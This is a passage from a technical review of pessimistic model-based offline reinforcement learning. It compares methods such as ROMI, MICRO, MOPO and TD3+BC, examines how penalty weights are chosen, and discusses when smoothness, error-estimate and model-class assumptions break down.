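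ROMI's lead over MOBILE is less secure, because MOBILE was trained for three million steps in its own paper. Without the random datasets, ROMI averages 95.7, while MOBILE's published scores average 96.7. On NeoRL, ROMI's total is 5.9 points higher than CQL's, or 0.7 points per dataset. That lead could easily be chance, since ROMI's total has a standard error of about 4.6, assuming independent errors. On D4RL's six antmaze datasets, ROMI's total of 186.5 was well above RAMBO's 94.6 but about half of the 378 that Omura and colleagues list for IQL.

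### A ball of models is not a ball of states

ROMI's justification for sampling states near s′ is a proposition about Wasserstein balls. For a ball of radius ξ around P̂, Qiao and colleagues state that

min E_P′[V(s′)] = E_P̂[min V(x)], the inner minimum running over all x with ‖x − s′‖ ≤ ξ

If this identity were true, searching over all nearby distributions would reduce to searching near each predicted state. It holds for linear value functions, where both sides equal the average value minus ξ times the slope, but not in general. In the ditch example, with ξ = 0.1, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 1, because no state within 0.1 metres of the robot has a lower value. The identity can fail even when the value function is Lipschitz. If the edge is smoothed so that the value falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between 0.9 and 1 metre, the two sides are still 0.9 and 1.

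The proof in the paper's appendix correctly derives the dual formula with the multiplier p. Its last step then treats this formula as the dual of the right-hand side and concludes that the two sides are equal. That step fails for two reasons. The right-hand side limits the move from each predicted state separately, so its dual needs a separate multiplier for each state, while the Wasserstein ball has one limit shared by all of them. And even for a single predicted state, a constrained minimum can be higher than its dual value when the function isn't convex, as happens at the ditch.

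The identity does hold for the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the longest move in a transport plan chosen to make that move as short as possible. A ball of radius ξ in that distance contains exactly the distributions that can be reached by moving no probability farther than ξ. ROMI's loss therefore still corresponds to a sensible worst case, but ξ has to cover the largest prediction error rather than the average. If the robot really has a 10 per cent chance of ending up a metre away, the W₁ error is 0.1, but ξ must be 1 for ROMI to include the ditch.

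The mistake can only make the method too optimistic. Moving every state by at most ξ is one way to stay inside the W₁ ball, so the right-hand side can't be lower than the left. The definitions also don't match, because ROMI's uncertainty set limits the average distance over the dataset, while the proposition assumes a separate limit for each state-action pair.

Qiao and colleagues separately prove that ROMI's Q-values exceed the true ones by at most γ/(1 − γ) times a generalisation error. The proof doesn't use the faulty identity, but it computes the "true" values with the fitted dynamics, so it doesn't account for the error in the fit.

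### The lowest value in an ensemble

Liu and colleagues take the same step from a ball of models to a ball of states, but their method, MICRO, leaves the dynamics model alone. It changes the Bellman update instead. Recorded transitions get the ordinary target, while imagined ones get a target based on the lowest value in a set of possible next states. The program builds this set by taking one prediction from each network in an ensemble. Leaving out soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness, the target is

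r + γ[Q̂(s′, a′) − β(V̂(s′) − min V̂(x))]

where s′ is the prediction of a randomly chosen network, and the minimum runs over the predictions x of all the networks. With β = 0 this is the ordinary target, and with β = 1 it is based on the worst prediction.

The Wasserstein radius no longer appears in the program, which is now very similar to MOBILE. In the earlier example, where one network predicts the road and the other the ditch, MICRO with β = 1 deducts 45 when s′ is on the road and nothing when it is in the ditch. The average, 22.5, equals MOBILE's penalty. Both penalties are zero if the networks make the same mistake.

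MICRO averages 97.1 on nine D4RL datasets, close to MOBILE's 96.7 and above RAMBO's 83.7. Its clearer advantage over RAMBO is speed, since it never retrains the model. A run took 13 hours on average, compared with 36 for RAMBO.

### If the deployed environment differs

A robust decision process can also protect against changes after training. Suppose the model's prediction is within W₁ distance ε₁ of the environment that produced the data, and the deployment environment is within ε₂ of that one. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the prediction contains the deployment environment. More data can shrink ε₁ but not ε₂, so pessimism about changes has to remain even for actions recorded thousands of times. If the environment has not changed, the policy gives up some return without any benefit. The dataset also has to cover the states that a good policy would visit in the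 changed environment, such as those of a robot stumbling under stronger gravity.

Liu and colleagues tested policies in simulators with 0.5 to 5 times the normal gravity and 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal friction. MICRO lost much less performance than MOBILE and RAMBO. MICRO's theory doesn't predict this, because disagreement between networks trained on the same data gives no information about a change in gravity.

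They also added errors to the states the policies observed. In Walker2d, MICRO did best when the errors were random or chosen to change the policy's action as much as possible. RAMBO did better when large errors were chosen to produce the action with the lowest Q-value. In HalfCheetah, RAMBO did better under both kinds of deliberately chosen error.

### Between the average model and the worst one

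Training a policy against the single worst model can lose a lot of return. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, object that a robust decision process does not account for how likely each model is, both inside and outside the uncertainty set. The maximin problem gives two policies the same value if they perform equally well under the worst model, even if one is much better under all the others.

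They replace the set with a belief, which is a probability distribution over candidate models. At each step, the algorithm draws N models from the belief, ranks them by the value they predict, and uses the k-th lowest:

Q(s, a) = r + γE[k-th lowest of E[Q(s′, a′)] among the N models]

The outer average runs over the random draws. Suppose the belief assigns a 90 per cent probability to a right turn leading to open road worth 10, and 10 per cent to it leading to a ditch worth 2. With N = 10 and k = 2, the algorithm uses the ditch whenever at least two of the ten draws predict it, which happens 26 per cent of the time.

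| Rule | Probability given to the ditch | Value of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the belief | 10% | 9.2 |
| Second lowest of 10 | 26% | 7.9 |
| Lowest of 10 | 65% | 4.8 |
| Worst model | 100% | 2.0 |

Guo and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with a reweighted belief. If F is the share of the belief that predicts a lower value than a given model does, that model's weight is proportional to

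F^(k−1) × (1 − F)^(N−k)

The weight peaks at the quantile (k − 1)/(N − 1), the 11th percentile for N = 10 and k = 2. With N = k = 1, the method is ordinary model-based learning. As N grows with the peak quantile held fixed, the weight concentrates on a single model, and the method becomes a robust decision process. Increasing N or decreasing k lowers the values, so both numbers directly control the pessimism.

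In the experiments, the belief gives equal probability to each network in an ensemble, so it can't include an outcome that none of them predicts. With N = 10 and k = 2 for every task, the method averaged 88.2 on 18 D4RL datasets. EDAC, a model-free method tuned for each task, averaged 85.2, and MOReL averaged 65.1. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the method scored 75.6 and the best recorded trajectory scored 45.0, so the learned policy must have moved well beyond the recorded behaviour.

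Guo and colleagues also varied k on the medium datasets and compared each policy's real score with its score in the pessimistic process.

| k | Hopper, real / pessimistic | Walker2d, real / pessimistic | HalfCheetah, real / pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.2 / 91.6 | 82.6 / 33.3 | 70.7 / 63.1 |
| 2 | 106.8 / 105.2 | 94.2 / 77.2 | 75.6 / 67.3 |
| 3 | 90.8 / 106.6 | 105.1 / 82.5 | 77.3 / 70.1 |

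The pessimistic score stayed below the real one in eight of the nine cases. Policies did better on Walker2d and HalfCheetah with less pessimism. On Hopper, raising k from 2 to 3 increased the pessimistic score slightly, but the real score fell to 15.8 points below it, and the standard deviation of the real score between runs grew from 0.2 to 17.5.

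## How is the strength of the penalty chosen?

Every pessimistic method has a parameter that sets how pessimistic it is, such as a penalty weight, a distance threshold or the rank k in Guo and colleagues' belief over models. The best value differs from task to task. For example, raising k from 2 to 3 gave a better policy on Walker2d and a worse one on Hopper. RAMBO's scores barely changed with its weight until training broke down. ROMI uses a radius instead of a weight, but the radius also has to be chosen. Most published results depend on trying several values in the real environment, which offline learning rules out in principle.

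### The weight that theory prescribes

MOPO's theorem does specify a weight. For the total variation bound with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is

λ = γ × r_max/(1 − γ) = 0.99 × 1/0.01 = 99

A model error of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 0.99 per step, nearly as large as the maximum reward. In a deterministic simulator, where any slight error makes the total variation distance 1, almost every state-action pair receives the full penalty of 99. If episodes never end, a penalty that is the same everywhere lowers every policy's return equally, so the learner picks the same policy as it would without one.

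The Wasserstein weight is γ times the Lipschitz constant of the true value function, which is unknown. In the corridor example, each step multiplies the robot's distance from the centre line by c. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre and the robot's steering doesn't depend on its position, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/(1 − γc). A small error in estimating c can therefore change the weight a lot. For γ = 0.99, this bound gives a weight of 9.1 if c = 0.9 and 99 if c = 1. If c = 1.02, no finite weight is guaranteed to be enough.

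Yu and colleagues also argue against using the theoretical value of λ in their program because its error estimate, u, is a heuristic. If u underestimates the true error, λ should be larger, and if u overestimates it, λ should be smaller. But a single λ can fully correct u only if u is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose u is 0.02 metres in two places, and the true error is 0.02 metres in one and 0.3 metres in the other. The second place needs a weight 15 times as large as the first.

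### Fixed weights

Most programs therefore leave the weight to the user. The table shows some of the values that researchers settled on.

| Method | What the weight multiplies | Values tried | Values chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Largest predicted spread | Mostly 1 and 5 | 0.5 to 5 over 12 D4RL datasets |
| Q-DOT | Squared distance between actions (W₂²) | 1 to 400 | 20 for running robots, 20 for antmaze, 400 for kitchen |
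| Adversarial Wasserstein | Distance between actions (W₁) | 0.3 to 400 | 3 for running robots, 1 for antmaze, 30 for kitchen |
| TD3+BC | Rescaled Q-value | 1 to 4 | 2.5 for every dataset |

The weights vary partly because some multiply the squared distance between actions and others the plain distance. Omura and colleagues included large weights for Q-DOT because action differences are often below 1, and squaring makes them very small. For the running robots, a weight of 20 on the squared distance gives the same penalty as a weight of 3 on the plain distance when actions are 0.15 apart. When actions are closer than that, the squared penalty is smaller.

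Q-DOT needs a weight 20 times as large for the kitchen tasks as for the running robots, even though the method and the distance are the same, so units can't explain the difference. The penalty's strength matters relative to the Q-values, which depend on the task's rewards and the quality of the data. A weight that works on one family of tasks is therefore poor evidence about what will work on another. Omura and colleagues tried no weight above the kitchen's 400, so the best weight there may be higher.

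Comparisons between distances can go wrong for the same reason. Wu and colleagues searched weights from 3 to 300 for MMD, from 0.1 to 10 for KL and from 0.3 to 30 for the Wasserstein distance. KL looked worse than MMD when they used MMD's best settings for both, but the difference vanished once they tuned each separately. They suggest that proper settings may matter more than any other design choice they examined.

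### Scaling by the size of the Q-values

TD3+BC gets by with one setting because it adjusts for the scale of the rewards. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the weight on the Q-value is

λ = α / (average of |Q̂(s, a)| over the batch), with α = 2.5

and the squared distance to the recorded action has a fixed weight of 1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the Q-values by 10 and divides λ by 10, which leaves the balance unchanged. The rule amounts to an exchange rate. An action whose Q-value is higher by 1 per cent of the average is worth a squared distance of 0.025, or a move of 0.16 on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. A gain of 10 per cent is worth a move of 0.5.

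The results were almost the same for α = 2 and α = 3, but worse on some tasks at α = 1, which favours imitation, and at α = 4, which favours the Q-values. That range is narrow compared with Q-DOT's.

The rule adjusts for multiplying all rewards by a constant, but not for adding a constant to them. If γ = 0.99 and episodes never end, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 100. This should not change the choice between policies, but if the Q-values averaged 100 before, λ halves and the learner moves closer to imitation.

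### Holding a distance below a threshold

Another option is to choose a distance and let the program find the weight. BEAR sets a threshold ε on the MMD between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. It raises the penalty weight α while the average distance D is above ε and lowers it while D is below. With a step size η, the update is

α ← max(0, α + η(D − ε))

If D settles at ε, α stops changing. A threshold is in units of actions, so it has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the rewards.

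When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR at the recommended threshold of 0.05, however, the policy almost never met the constraint, and α kept rising throughout training. BEAR was in effect using a large penalty weight. They then compared adaptive and fixed weights, trying five thresholds from 0.015 to 1.5 for the adaptive version and five values of α for the fixed one. Both usually beat the half-trained policy by a wide margin, but the fixed weight had a consistent, modest advantage.

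A Wasserstein threshold can be impossible for a deterministic policy to meet, because W₂² is then never smaller than the variance of the recorded actions. If those actions have a standard deviation of 0.3, W₂² is at least 0.09. With a threshold of 0.05, α would rise without limit, and the policy would end up copying the average recorded action. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how much the behaviour policy's actions vary in each state, which is hard to tell from a single recorded action.

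Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the weight of an uncertainty penalty instead. They choose a target Λ for the average charge λu and update λ to minimise

E[log λ × (Λ − λu(s, a))]

They modelled this on soft actor-critic's rule for adjusting randomness. If implemented as that rule usually is, with the bracket held constant during each step, the update raises λ when the charge is above Λ. A higher λ also raises the charge directly, so λ can settle only if the policy responds by avoiding uncertain pairs. If u did not change, the update would move the charge further from Λ, and holding it at Λ would require the opposite sign. Lu and colleagues report that λ tended to converge within the first 50 epochs and then stayed stable.

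With Λ = 1 on all 12 D4RL datasets, their version of MOPO averaged 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings tuned to each dataset. However, their version also used longer rollouts, more networks and a different uncertainty estimate, so the adaptive rule accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Weight, uncertainty estimate and rollout length

The main subject of Lu and colleagues' study is how these settings depend on one another. In the earlier example of two networks whose predictions differ by 0.3 metres, MOPO's estimate is 0.02 and MOReL's is 0.3. Lu and colleagues favour the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines each network's spread with the disagreement between networks:

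σ² = average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − (average of μᵢ)²

Here it comes to 0.15, and the variance, σ², is 0.023. With the same λ, the penalty would differ by a factor of up to 15.

Rescaling λ can't make all these penalties equivalent, because doubling the standard deviation doubles a penalty based on it but quadruples one based on the variance. Lu and colleagues never got good results with the variance on Hopper, but it brought significant gains on HalfCheetah. The number of networks also matters, because MOPO and MOReL take a maximum over the ensemble, which tends to grow as networks are added. A λ tuned for seven networks may therefore be too strong for twelve.

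The ensemble standard deviation also tracked the true prediction error slightly better than MOPO's estimate. On data from other policies, its rank correlation with the error was 0.82 on HalfCheetah and 0.79 on Hopper, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 for MOPO's. On HalfCheetah rollouts from policies that exploited the model, the correlations fell to 0.61 for the ensemble standard deviation and 0.58 for MOPO's estimate, and changing the penalty's weight can't correct a wrong ranking of the errors.

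Rollout length changes how often the policy runs into errors. Lu and colleagues found that errors along a rollout come in spikes, and predictions can become accurate again afterwards. They conclude that long rollouts are usable if the penalty is large enough to discourage the spikes. To test this, they ran an automated search over the estimate, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks for each dataset. The table shows the normalised scores for five of the 12 results.

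| Dataset | Uncertainty estimate | λ | Steps per rollout | Score after search | Score with MOPO's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | Largest predicted spread | 5.90 | 5 | 90.8 | 66.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | Largest predicted spread | 39.08 | 43 | 105.8 | 24.9 |
| Hopper, medium | Ensemble standard deviation | 37.28 | 42 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Ensemble variance | 0.96 | 37 | 58.0 | 52.8 |
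| HalfCheetah, medium | Ensemble variance | 5.92 | 6 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Average of all 12 | | 0.21 to 39.08 | 5 to 47 | 65.2 | 34.2 |

(Three of the 12 weights are below 1, although the paper gives the search range as 1 to 100.)

The first two rows use the same estimate, and the longer rollouts come with a much larger weight. The pattern is weaker across the full set. Four other datasets combine rollouts of 37 steps or more with weights below 5, and in the two HalfCheetah rows of the table, the longer rollouts come with the smaller weight. The search does show that MOPO's grid of 1 and 5 missed much better settings, especially on Hopper.

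MOPO averaged 64.1 in Qiao and colleagues' rerun, which used different code and newer datasets. That is about as high as the result of Lu and colleagues' full search, so the code and data can matter as much as the penalty settings. MOPO's success was also largely limited to running robots. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) retested MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, a model-based method that lowers the critic's values on imagined data. On robotic-hand, kitchen and maze datasets, none of the three ranked above sixth out of ten algorithms or beat plain imitation. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that earlier researchers had fitted to the running robots. When Jackson and colleagues replaced MOPO's policy training with ReBRAC's, the resulting algorithm outperformed all three model-based methods on six of nine datasets.

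### Most published weights come from online tests

Yu and colleagues trained MOPO with several penalty weights and reported the one whose policy performed best in the simulator. Wu and colleagues also picked their settings by real return. Lu and colleagues' search took about 200 hours of computing per dataset and chose among policies by their scores.

These tests give the researchers information that an offline learner doesn't have. Lu and colleagues' average scores suggest how much this information helps. One adaptive setting for all datasets scored 49.0, the better of two settings on each dataset scored 57.8, and the full search scored 65.2. They based even the single setting on an analysis of HalfCheetah and Hopper data from the same benchmark.

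The learner's own estimate of its return can't replace a test for choosing λ. For any fixed policy, the penalised estimate Ĵ(π) − λ × penalty(π) falls or stays the same as λ rises, so its maximum over policies does too. Picking the λ with the highest penalised estimate therefore leads to λ = 0, which removes all protection against model error. Leaving the penalty out of the estimate doesn't help, because a weak penalty allows large overestimates of the return.

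Wu and colleagues plotted the average learned Q-value against the real return for many settings and random seeds. The Q-values predicted performance poorly, even when they stayed within a reasonable range.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from the recorded data. It faces the same shortage of evidence about untried actions, and importance sampling has the added problem of exponentially growing ratios. In 2019 Wu and colleagues described off-policy evaluation as an open problem, with limited success on complex continuous control. They noted that choosing a weight requires only ranking the policies, which may be easier than estimating each return. For example, an estimator that overestimates every return by the same amount would still rank the policies correctly.

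Jackson and colleagues describe two earlier attempts at selection with few or no tests. Paine and colleagues estimated performance entirely offline, but only for imitation and two critic-based methods that newer algorithms have outperformed. Smith and colleagues first calibrated their offline estimates on policies of known quality, so their method requires such policies to be available already.

Besides the weight, the choice of when to stop training can affect the result. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that the return of offline-trained policies still varied considerably between evaluations near the end of training. In preliminary runs on smaller datasets, Wu and colleagues also had trouble finding any setting that worked consistently across random seeds.

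### Counting the tests

Jackson and colleagues propose to count online tests openly. They distinguish four versions of the problem:

1. Train one policy and deploy it without any test.
2. Train several policies, test them a limited number of times and deploy the best.
3. Train several policies, deploy one, and switch between them according to how they perform.
4. Deploy one policy and continue training it on new data.

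In their view, many offline papers implicitly work on the second version, but with an unlimited number of tests.

They also define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting that is the same for every dataset. By this definition, Q-DOT with a weight of 20 on one family of tasks and 400 on another counts as one method only if its range includes both weights for every dataset.

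Their protocol measures how well a method does for a given number of test episodes:

1. Draw 20 settings at random from the method's range, train a policy with each, and record its returns over many episodes.
2. Pick eight of these policies at random and let a selection algorithm test them, one episode at a time.
3. After each episode, note the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
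4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 500 random draws and average the results.

The selection algorithm is an upper confidence bound bandit. In the standard form, for returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it tests the policy with the highest value of

average return so far + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the total number of episodes and n is the number spent on that policy. The second term favours policies that the algorithm has rarely tested.

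After one episode, the algorithm can recommend only the policy it has just tried, so the curve starts at the average performance of the eight policies, which is what someone picking a setting blindly should expect. After many episodes, the curve approaches the performance of the best policy, which is closer to what papers usually report. The curve starts high if a method works well across a wide range of weights, and starts low and climbs if the method works well only with exactly the right weight.

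More tests can temporarily lead to a worse choice. On Hopper's medium data, Jackson and colleagues found a group of ReBRAC policies, which they call distractor policies, with mediocre average returns but best episodes that beat those of better policies. Suppose a good policy always scores 60, while a distractor scores 90 a third of the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 50. After one episode each, the distractor has a one-third chance of looking better. With four independent distractors, the chance that at least one looks better is 80 per cent. The choice gets worse while the algorithm is trying each policy for the first time, and recovers as it collects more episodes. Earlier work that assumed every test gave an accurate estimate could not show this effect.

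No algorithm was consistently best across nine varied datasets. ReBRAC led for at least one number of tests on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. The curves still depend on each method's range of settings, which Jackson and colleagues took from the original papers. Researchers chose those ranges with the help of earlier online tests, often on the same benchmark, so the protocol doesn't count all the tests behind a result.

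### Can a score for the dataset set the weight?

If the best weight depends on data quality, measuring that quality might replace some of the tests. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) give evidence of this dependence in *Expert or Not?*, where they trained TD3+BC with 12 values of α. As α rose and imitation counted for less, scores on low-quality data improved, while scores on high-quality data fell or stayed the same.

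Their measure of quality, the Bellman–Wasserstein distance, compares the behaviour policy with a random one. It first trains a critic Q_b to evaluate the behaviour policy. It then pairs recorded actions a with random actions a′ in the same state, at a cost of

Q_b(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖²

The score is the lowest average cost over all pairings, apart from a smoothing term that makes it easier to compute. Computing it takes about ten minutes on an older graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time it takes to train a policy.

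On datasets that Asadulaev and colleagues generated at seven levels of quality, the score correlated more strongly than simpler measures with the average performance of several offline algorithms. The D4RL results are less impressive:

| Hopper dataset | Average score of seven algorithms | Bellman–Wasserstein distance | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 21.7 | 0.84 |
| Medium-replay | 75.9 | 237.6 | 2.38 |
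| Medium | 62.2 | 306.4 | 3.10 |
| Medium-expert | 92.8 | 356.8 | 3.36 |
| Expert | 99.8 | 391.4 | 3.61 |

The distance ranks the medium data above the medium-replay data, although the algorithms did better on the medium-replay data. The average recorded reward, which requires no training, puts the five datasets in the same order as the distance on all three robots, including this incorrect ranking.

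The formula helps to explain why. The average of Q_b(s, a′) is the same for every pairing, so only the squared distance depends on the transport plan. In HalfCheetah, this distance is at most 24 if actions stay between −1 and 1, while the scores reach 1,186. The critic's average value for random actions therefore makes up most of the score and is its upper limit. On all 15 datasets, the score exceeds the critic's average value for recorded actions. If the program follows the printed formula, the critic must rate random actions above recorded ones on average, which suggests that the score partly measures the overestimation that pessimism is meant to prevent.

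The distance doesn't yet help to set the penalty weight, because Asadulaev and colleagues give no rule for converting one into the other. Such a rule would also have to work across tasks with different scales. For example, HalfCheetah's medium data have a distance of 469 and an average algorithm score of 45, while Hopper's expert data have a distance of 391 and an average score of 100. Fitting a separate rule for each robot would require datasets whose best weights are already known, and finding those weights takes online tests.

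Asadulaev and colleagues also added the distance as a term in IQL's objective, to push the learned policy away from random behaviour. After a million updates, the average score over three seeds rose from 82.2 to 86.5 on HalfCheetah and from 81.1 to 98.5 on Walker2d, but fell from 95.0 to 89.1 on Hopper. In the algorithm they list for this version, the new term has its own weight, which is another setting to choose.

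## When do the assumptions behind the guarantees fail?

A well-chosen penalty weight gives no protection if the bound behind it rests on a false assumption. Different bounds in the earlier sections assume that values change gradually, that error estimates are never too small, that distance reflects consequences, that the true model is among the candidates, or that the data cover a good policy. Each of these assumptions can fail in an ordinary problem, though a weaker one often preserves part of the guarantee.

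### Values that change too fast

A Wasserstein penalty multiplies a distance by a Lipschitz constant, and Fan and Ramadge doubt that value functions usually have one. When a robot is at the edge of stability, a small push on its leg can make it fall and collect poor rewards from then on, so two nearly identical states can have very different values. They add that even a finite constant is hard to verify and can be very large.

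The value function's slope can be infinite even if the reward and transitions have no jumps. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) gives an example with a single action. The state s is a number between −1 and 1, the reward is s, and each step multiplies s by 1.15 until it reaches −1 or 1. With γ = 0.75, the value function is steepest at s = 0, where its slope is 1/(1 − 0.75 × 1.15) = 7.27. With γ = 0.9, the slope at 0 is infinite, because the gap between two nearby starting points grows by 15 per cent per step while discounting removes only 10 per cent.

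In general, the standard theory guarantees a Lipschitz Q-function only if

γ × L_p × (1 + L_π) < 1

where L_p is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and L_π that of the policy. Maran and colleagues call this condition very demanding. Discount factors are usually close to 1, L_p < 1 would make all states converge under the same actions, and a policy with L_π near 0 barely responds to the state.

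They also prove that the value function of a Lipschitz environment and policy always satisfies a weaker condition, Hölder continuity:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ C × ‖s − s′‖^α, for some α that may be below 1

In the example with γ = 0.9, V(0) = 0, V(0.01) = 0.91 and V(0.0001) = 0.034. Moving 100 times closer to 0 makes the difference in value only about 27 times smaller. So a guarantee based on this condition still holds, but it improves more slowly as the policy or model becomes more accurate.

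Noise can restore the stronger condition. Suppose the value jumps by 50 at one steering angle, and the executed angle differs from the intended one by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Averaged over the noise, the value changes by at most about 20 per degree. Maran and colleagues use this effect to get stronger guarantees for imitating an expert whose actions are perturbed during recording. However, these guarantees compare the learner with the noisy expert, who may perform worse than the expert without noise.

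### Small errors over many steps

The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics also determines how fast prediction errors can build up. Suppose the model's next-state distribution is within a W₁ distance of Δ from the true one for every state and action, and let δ(n) be the distance after n steps of a fixed action sequence. Asadi and colleagues show that each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds at most Δ:

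δ(n) ≤ K × δ(n − 1) + Δ, and therefore δ(n) ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With Δ = 0.01, the bound on the error after fifty steps is 0.1 for K = 0.9, 0.5 for K = 1 and 11.6 for K = 1.1. The bound is exact if the model and the environment are linear and differ by a constant shift, because each new error then points in the same direction as the earlier ones instead of partly cancelling them.

K is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants, so training a very smooth model can lower K, but it can also raise the model error Δ. If the environment multiplies s by 1.1 and the model multiplies it by 0.9, the prediction at s = 1 is already off by 0.2, and Δ is no longer 0.01. In experiments on two balancing tasks, Cart Pole and Pendulum, Asadi and colleagues got the best policies from models with an intermediate Lipschitz constant.

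The bound on the value is

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γ × L_r × Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

where V̂ is the value in the model and L_r the Lipschitz constant of the reward. (The paper states this for K < 1/2, but the derivation needs only γK < 1.) With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 for K = 1 and 9 for K = 1.1.

These figures can greatly overstate the risk of a policy that corrects deviations. Suppose the dynamics in the corridor are x′ = 1.1x + a. Under a fixed sequence of steering actions, errors grow by 10 per cent per step, but the policy a = −0.3x changes the dynamics to x′ = 0.8x, so errors shrink. Fan and Ramadge's condition doesn't reflect this because it adds the sizes of the two effects, which gives a constant of 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4 instead of 0.8.

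### Error estimates that are too small

MOPO's penalised return is a lower bound only if the estimate u is at least as large as the true model error. If u is sometimes too small, the same derivation still gives

J(π) ≥ J̃(π) − λ/(1 − γ) × E[shortfall], averaged over the policy's rollouts in the model

where the shortfall is the true error minus u, or zero if u is large enough. For the corridor example with λ = 1.8 and γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 0.1 metres at every step can make the penalised return too high by 1.8. If the shortfall occurs at only one step in a hundred, the excess is at most 0.018.

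Training can steer the policy towards rare mistakes in u, which would do little harm if the policy encountered them at random. A low average shortfall on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the shortfall will be low after training.

Two of the experiments described earlier show this kind of failure. In Lu and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, ensemble spread tracked the true error less well once policies exploited the model. In Guo and colleagues' test on Hopper with k = 3, the supposedly pessimistic score was higher than the real one. Neither experiment isolates cases where all the networks agreed on a false prediction, so we can't tell from them how often that happens.

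Reliable estimates exist for simple models. For linear regression on a feature vector φ(s, a), the usual allowance for error is

b(s, a) = β × √(φᵀ(Σφᵢφᵢᵀ + I)⁻¹φ)

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs, I is the identity matrix and β sets the confidence level. If each action at the junction has its own feature, this simplifies to β/√(N + 1) for an action recorded N times. The left turn, with 400 recordings, gets 0.05β, and the untried right turn gets β.

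Jiang and Xie note that such pointwise estimates are difficult to obtain beyond the linear case. A common heuristic is to use the last layer of a neural network as φ, but the guarantee then no longer holds. For example, a network trained on data with no right turns may give the right turn almost the same features as the left turn. The formula then gives both turns an allowance of about 0.05β.

Pessimism does not require an error estimate for each state and action. Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate Q-function that is roughly consistent with the Bellman equation on the data, and scores a policy by the lowest return any of them predicts. This is the value-function counterpart of Uehara and Sun's maximin over dynamics models. However, the optimisation is hard to carry out with neural networks, and the candidates must include the policy's true Q-function.

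### Distances that ignore consequences

The Wasserstein distance is useful only if states or actions that are close in the underlying distance tend to have similar values. Asadi and colleagues tested this on 100,000 randomly generated processes with ten states each, each paired with a random model. When the reward was the state's number, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error correlated strongly with the error in value. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage over total variation or KL.

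The obstacle example shows how a Wasserstein penalty on actions can fail. The data contain the actions −1 and +1 equally often, and the learned policy always takes the same action m. For any m between −1 and 1, W₁ is ½(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) = 1, so a W₁ penalty doesn't affect the choice of m in that range. W₂² is 1 + m², which is lower for the untried action 0 than for the recorded action +1 (1 versus 2). KL is much higher for the untried action, even when noise makes both values finite. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to all the actions, KL is about 43 for m = 0 and 0.69 for m = +1.

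Suppose that passing on either side is worth 10 and hitting the obstacle is worth −50, but the critic estimates 10 for every action. Its error rises from 0 at m = 1 to 60 at m = 0. If the rise is linear, the error's Lipschitz constant is 60, and the W₁ bound puts the gain at no less than 0 − 60 × 1 = −60 for both policies. The guarantee holds for both, since the true gain is −60 for the collision and 0 for passing on the right, but it gives no reason to prefer the safe policy. A W₂² penalty would make the colliding policy score higher.

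Besides using Ran and colleagues' distance to the nearest recorded example, we could change the distance between actions. If we measured it by the difference in true value, actions −1 and +1 would be 0 apart, and each would be 60 from action 0. W₁ would then be 0 for the safe policy and 60 for the one that collides, and the true value function would have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. But computing this distance requires the values the algorithm is trying to learn. A poor metric makes the Lipschitz constant large, so it is another form of the smoothness problem.

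### When every candidate model is wrong

A maximin method also needs the true dynamics to be in its model class. If no model in the class is right everywhere, fitting one model and then optimising a policy in it can fail even with unlimited data. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a small example.

In one example, an agent picks one of ten rooms and then one of ten keys. Key 1 opens only the exit of room 1, key 2 only that of room 2, and so on. The right key leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step, and any wrong key leads to a state with no reward. But every model in the class must assign each key the same probability of working in all ten rooms.

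All the rooms look equally good in any model the learner fits, so the policy picks one at random. It then uses the key with the highest value in the model, which is right for only one room in ten. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1, and this policy averages 0.81.

A model can still be right about everything a particular policy does. For the policy "room 3, key 3", that model is the one in which key 3 always works. It is wrong about key 3 in the other nine rooms, but the policy never enters them. Dong and colleagues call the error that remains along a policy's own path local misspecification, and here it is zero.

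Their method therefore chooses the policy and the model together. For each pair (π, T), it computes

J(π, T) − [model loss + V_max × uncovered share] / (1 − γ)

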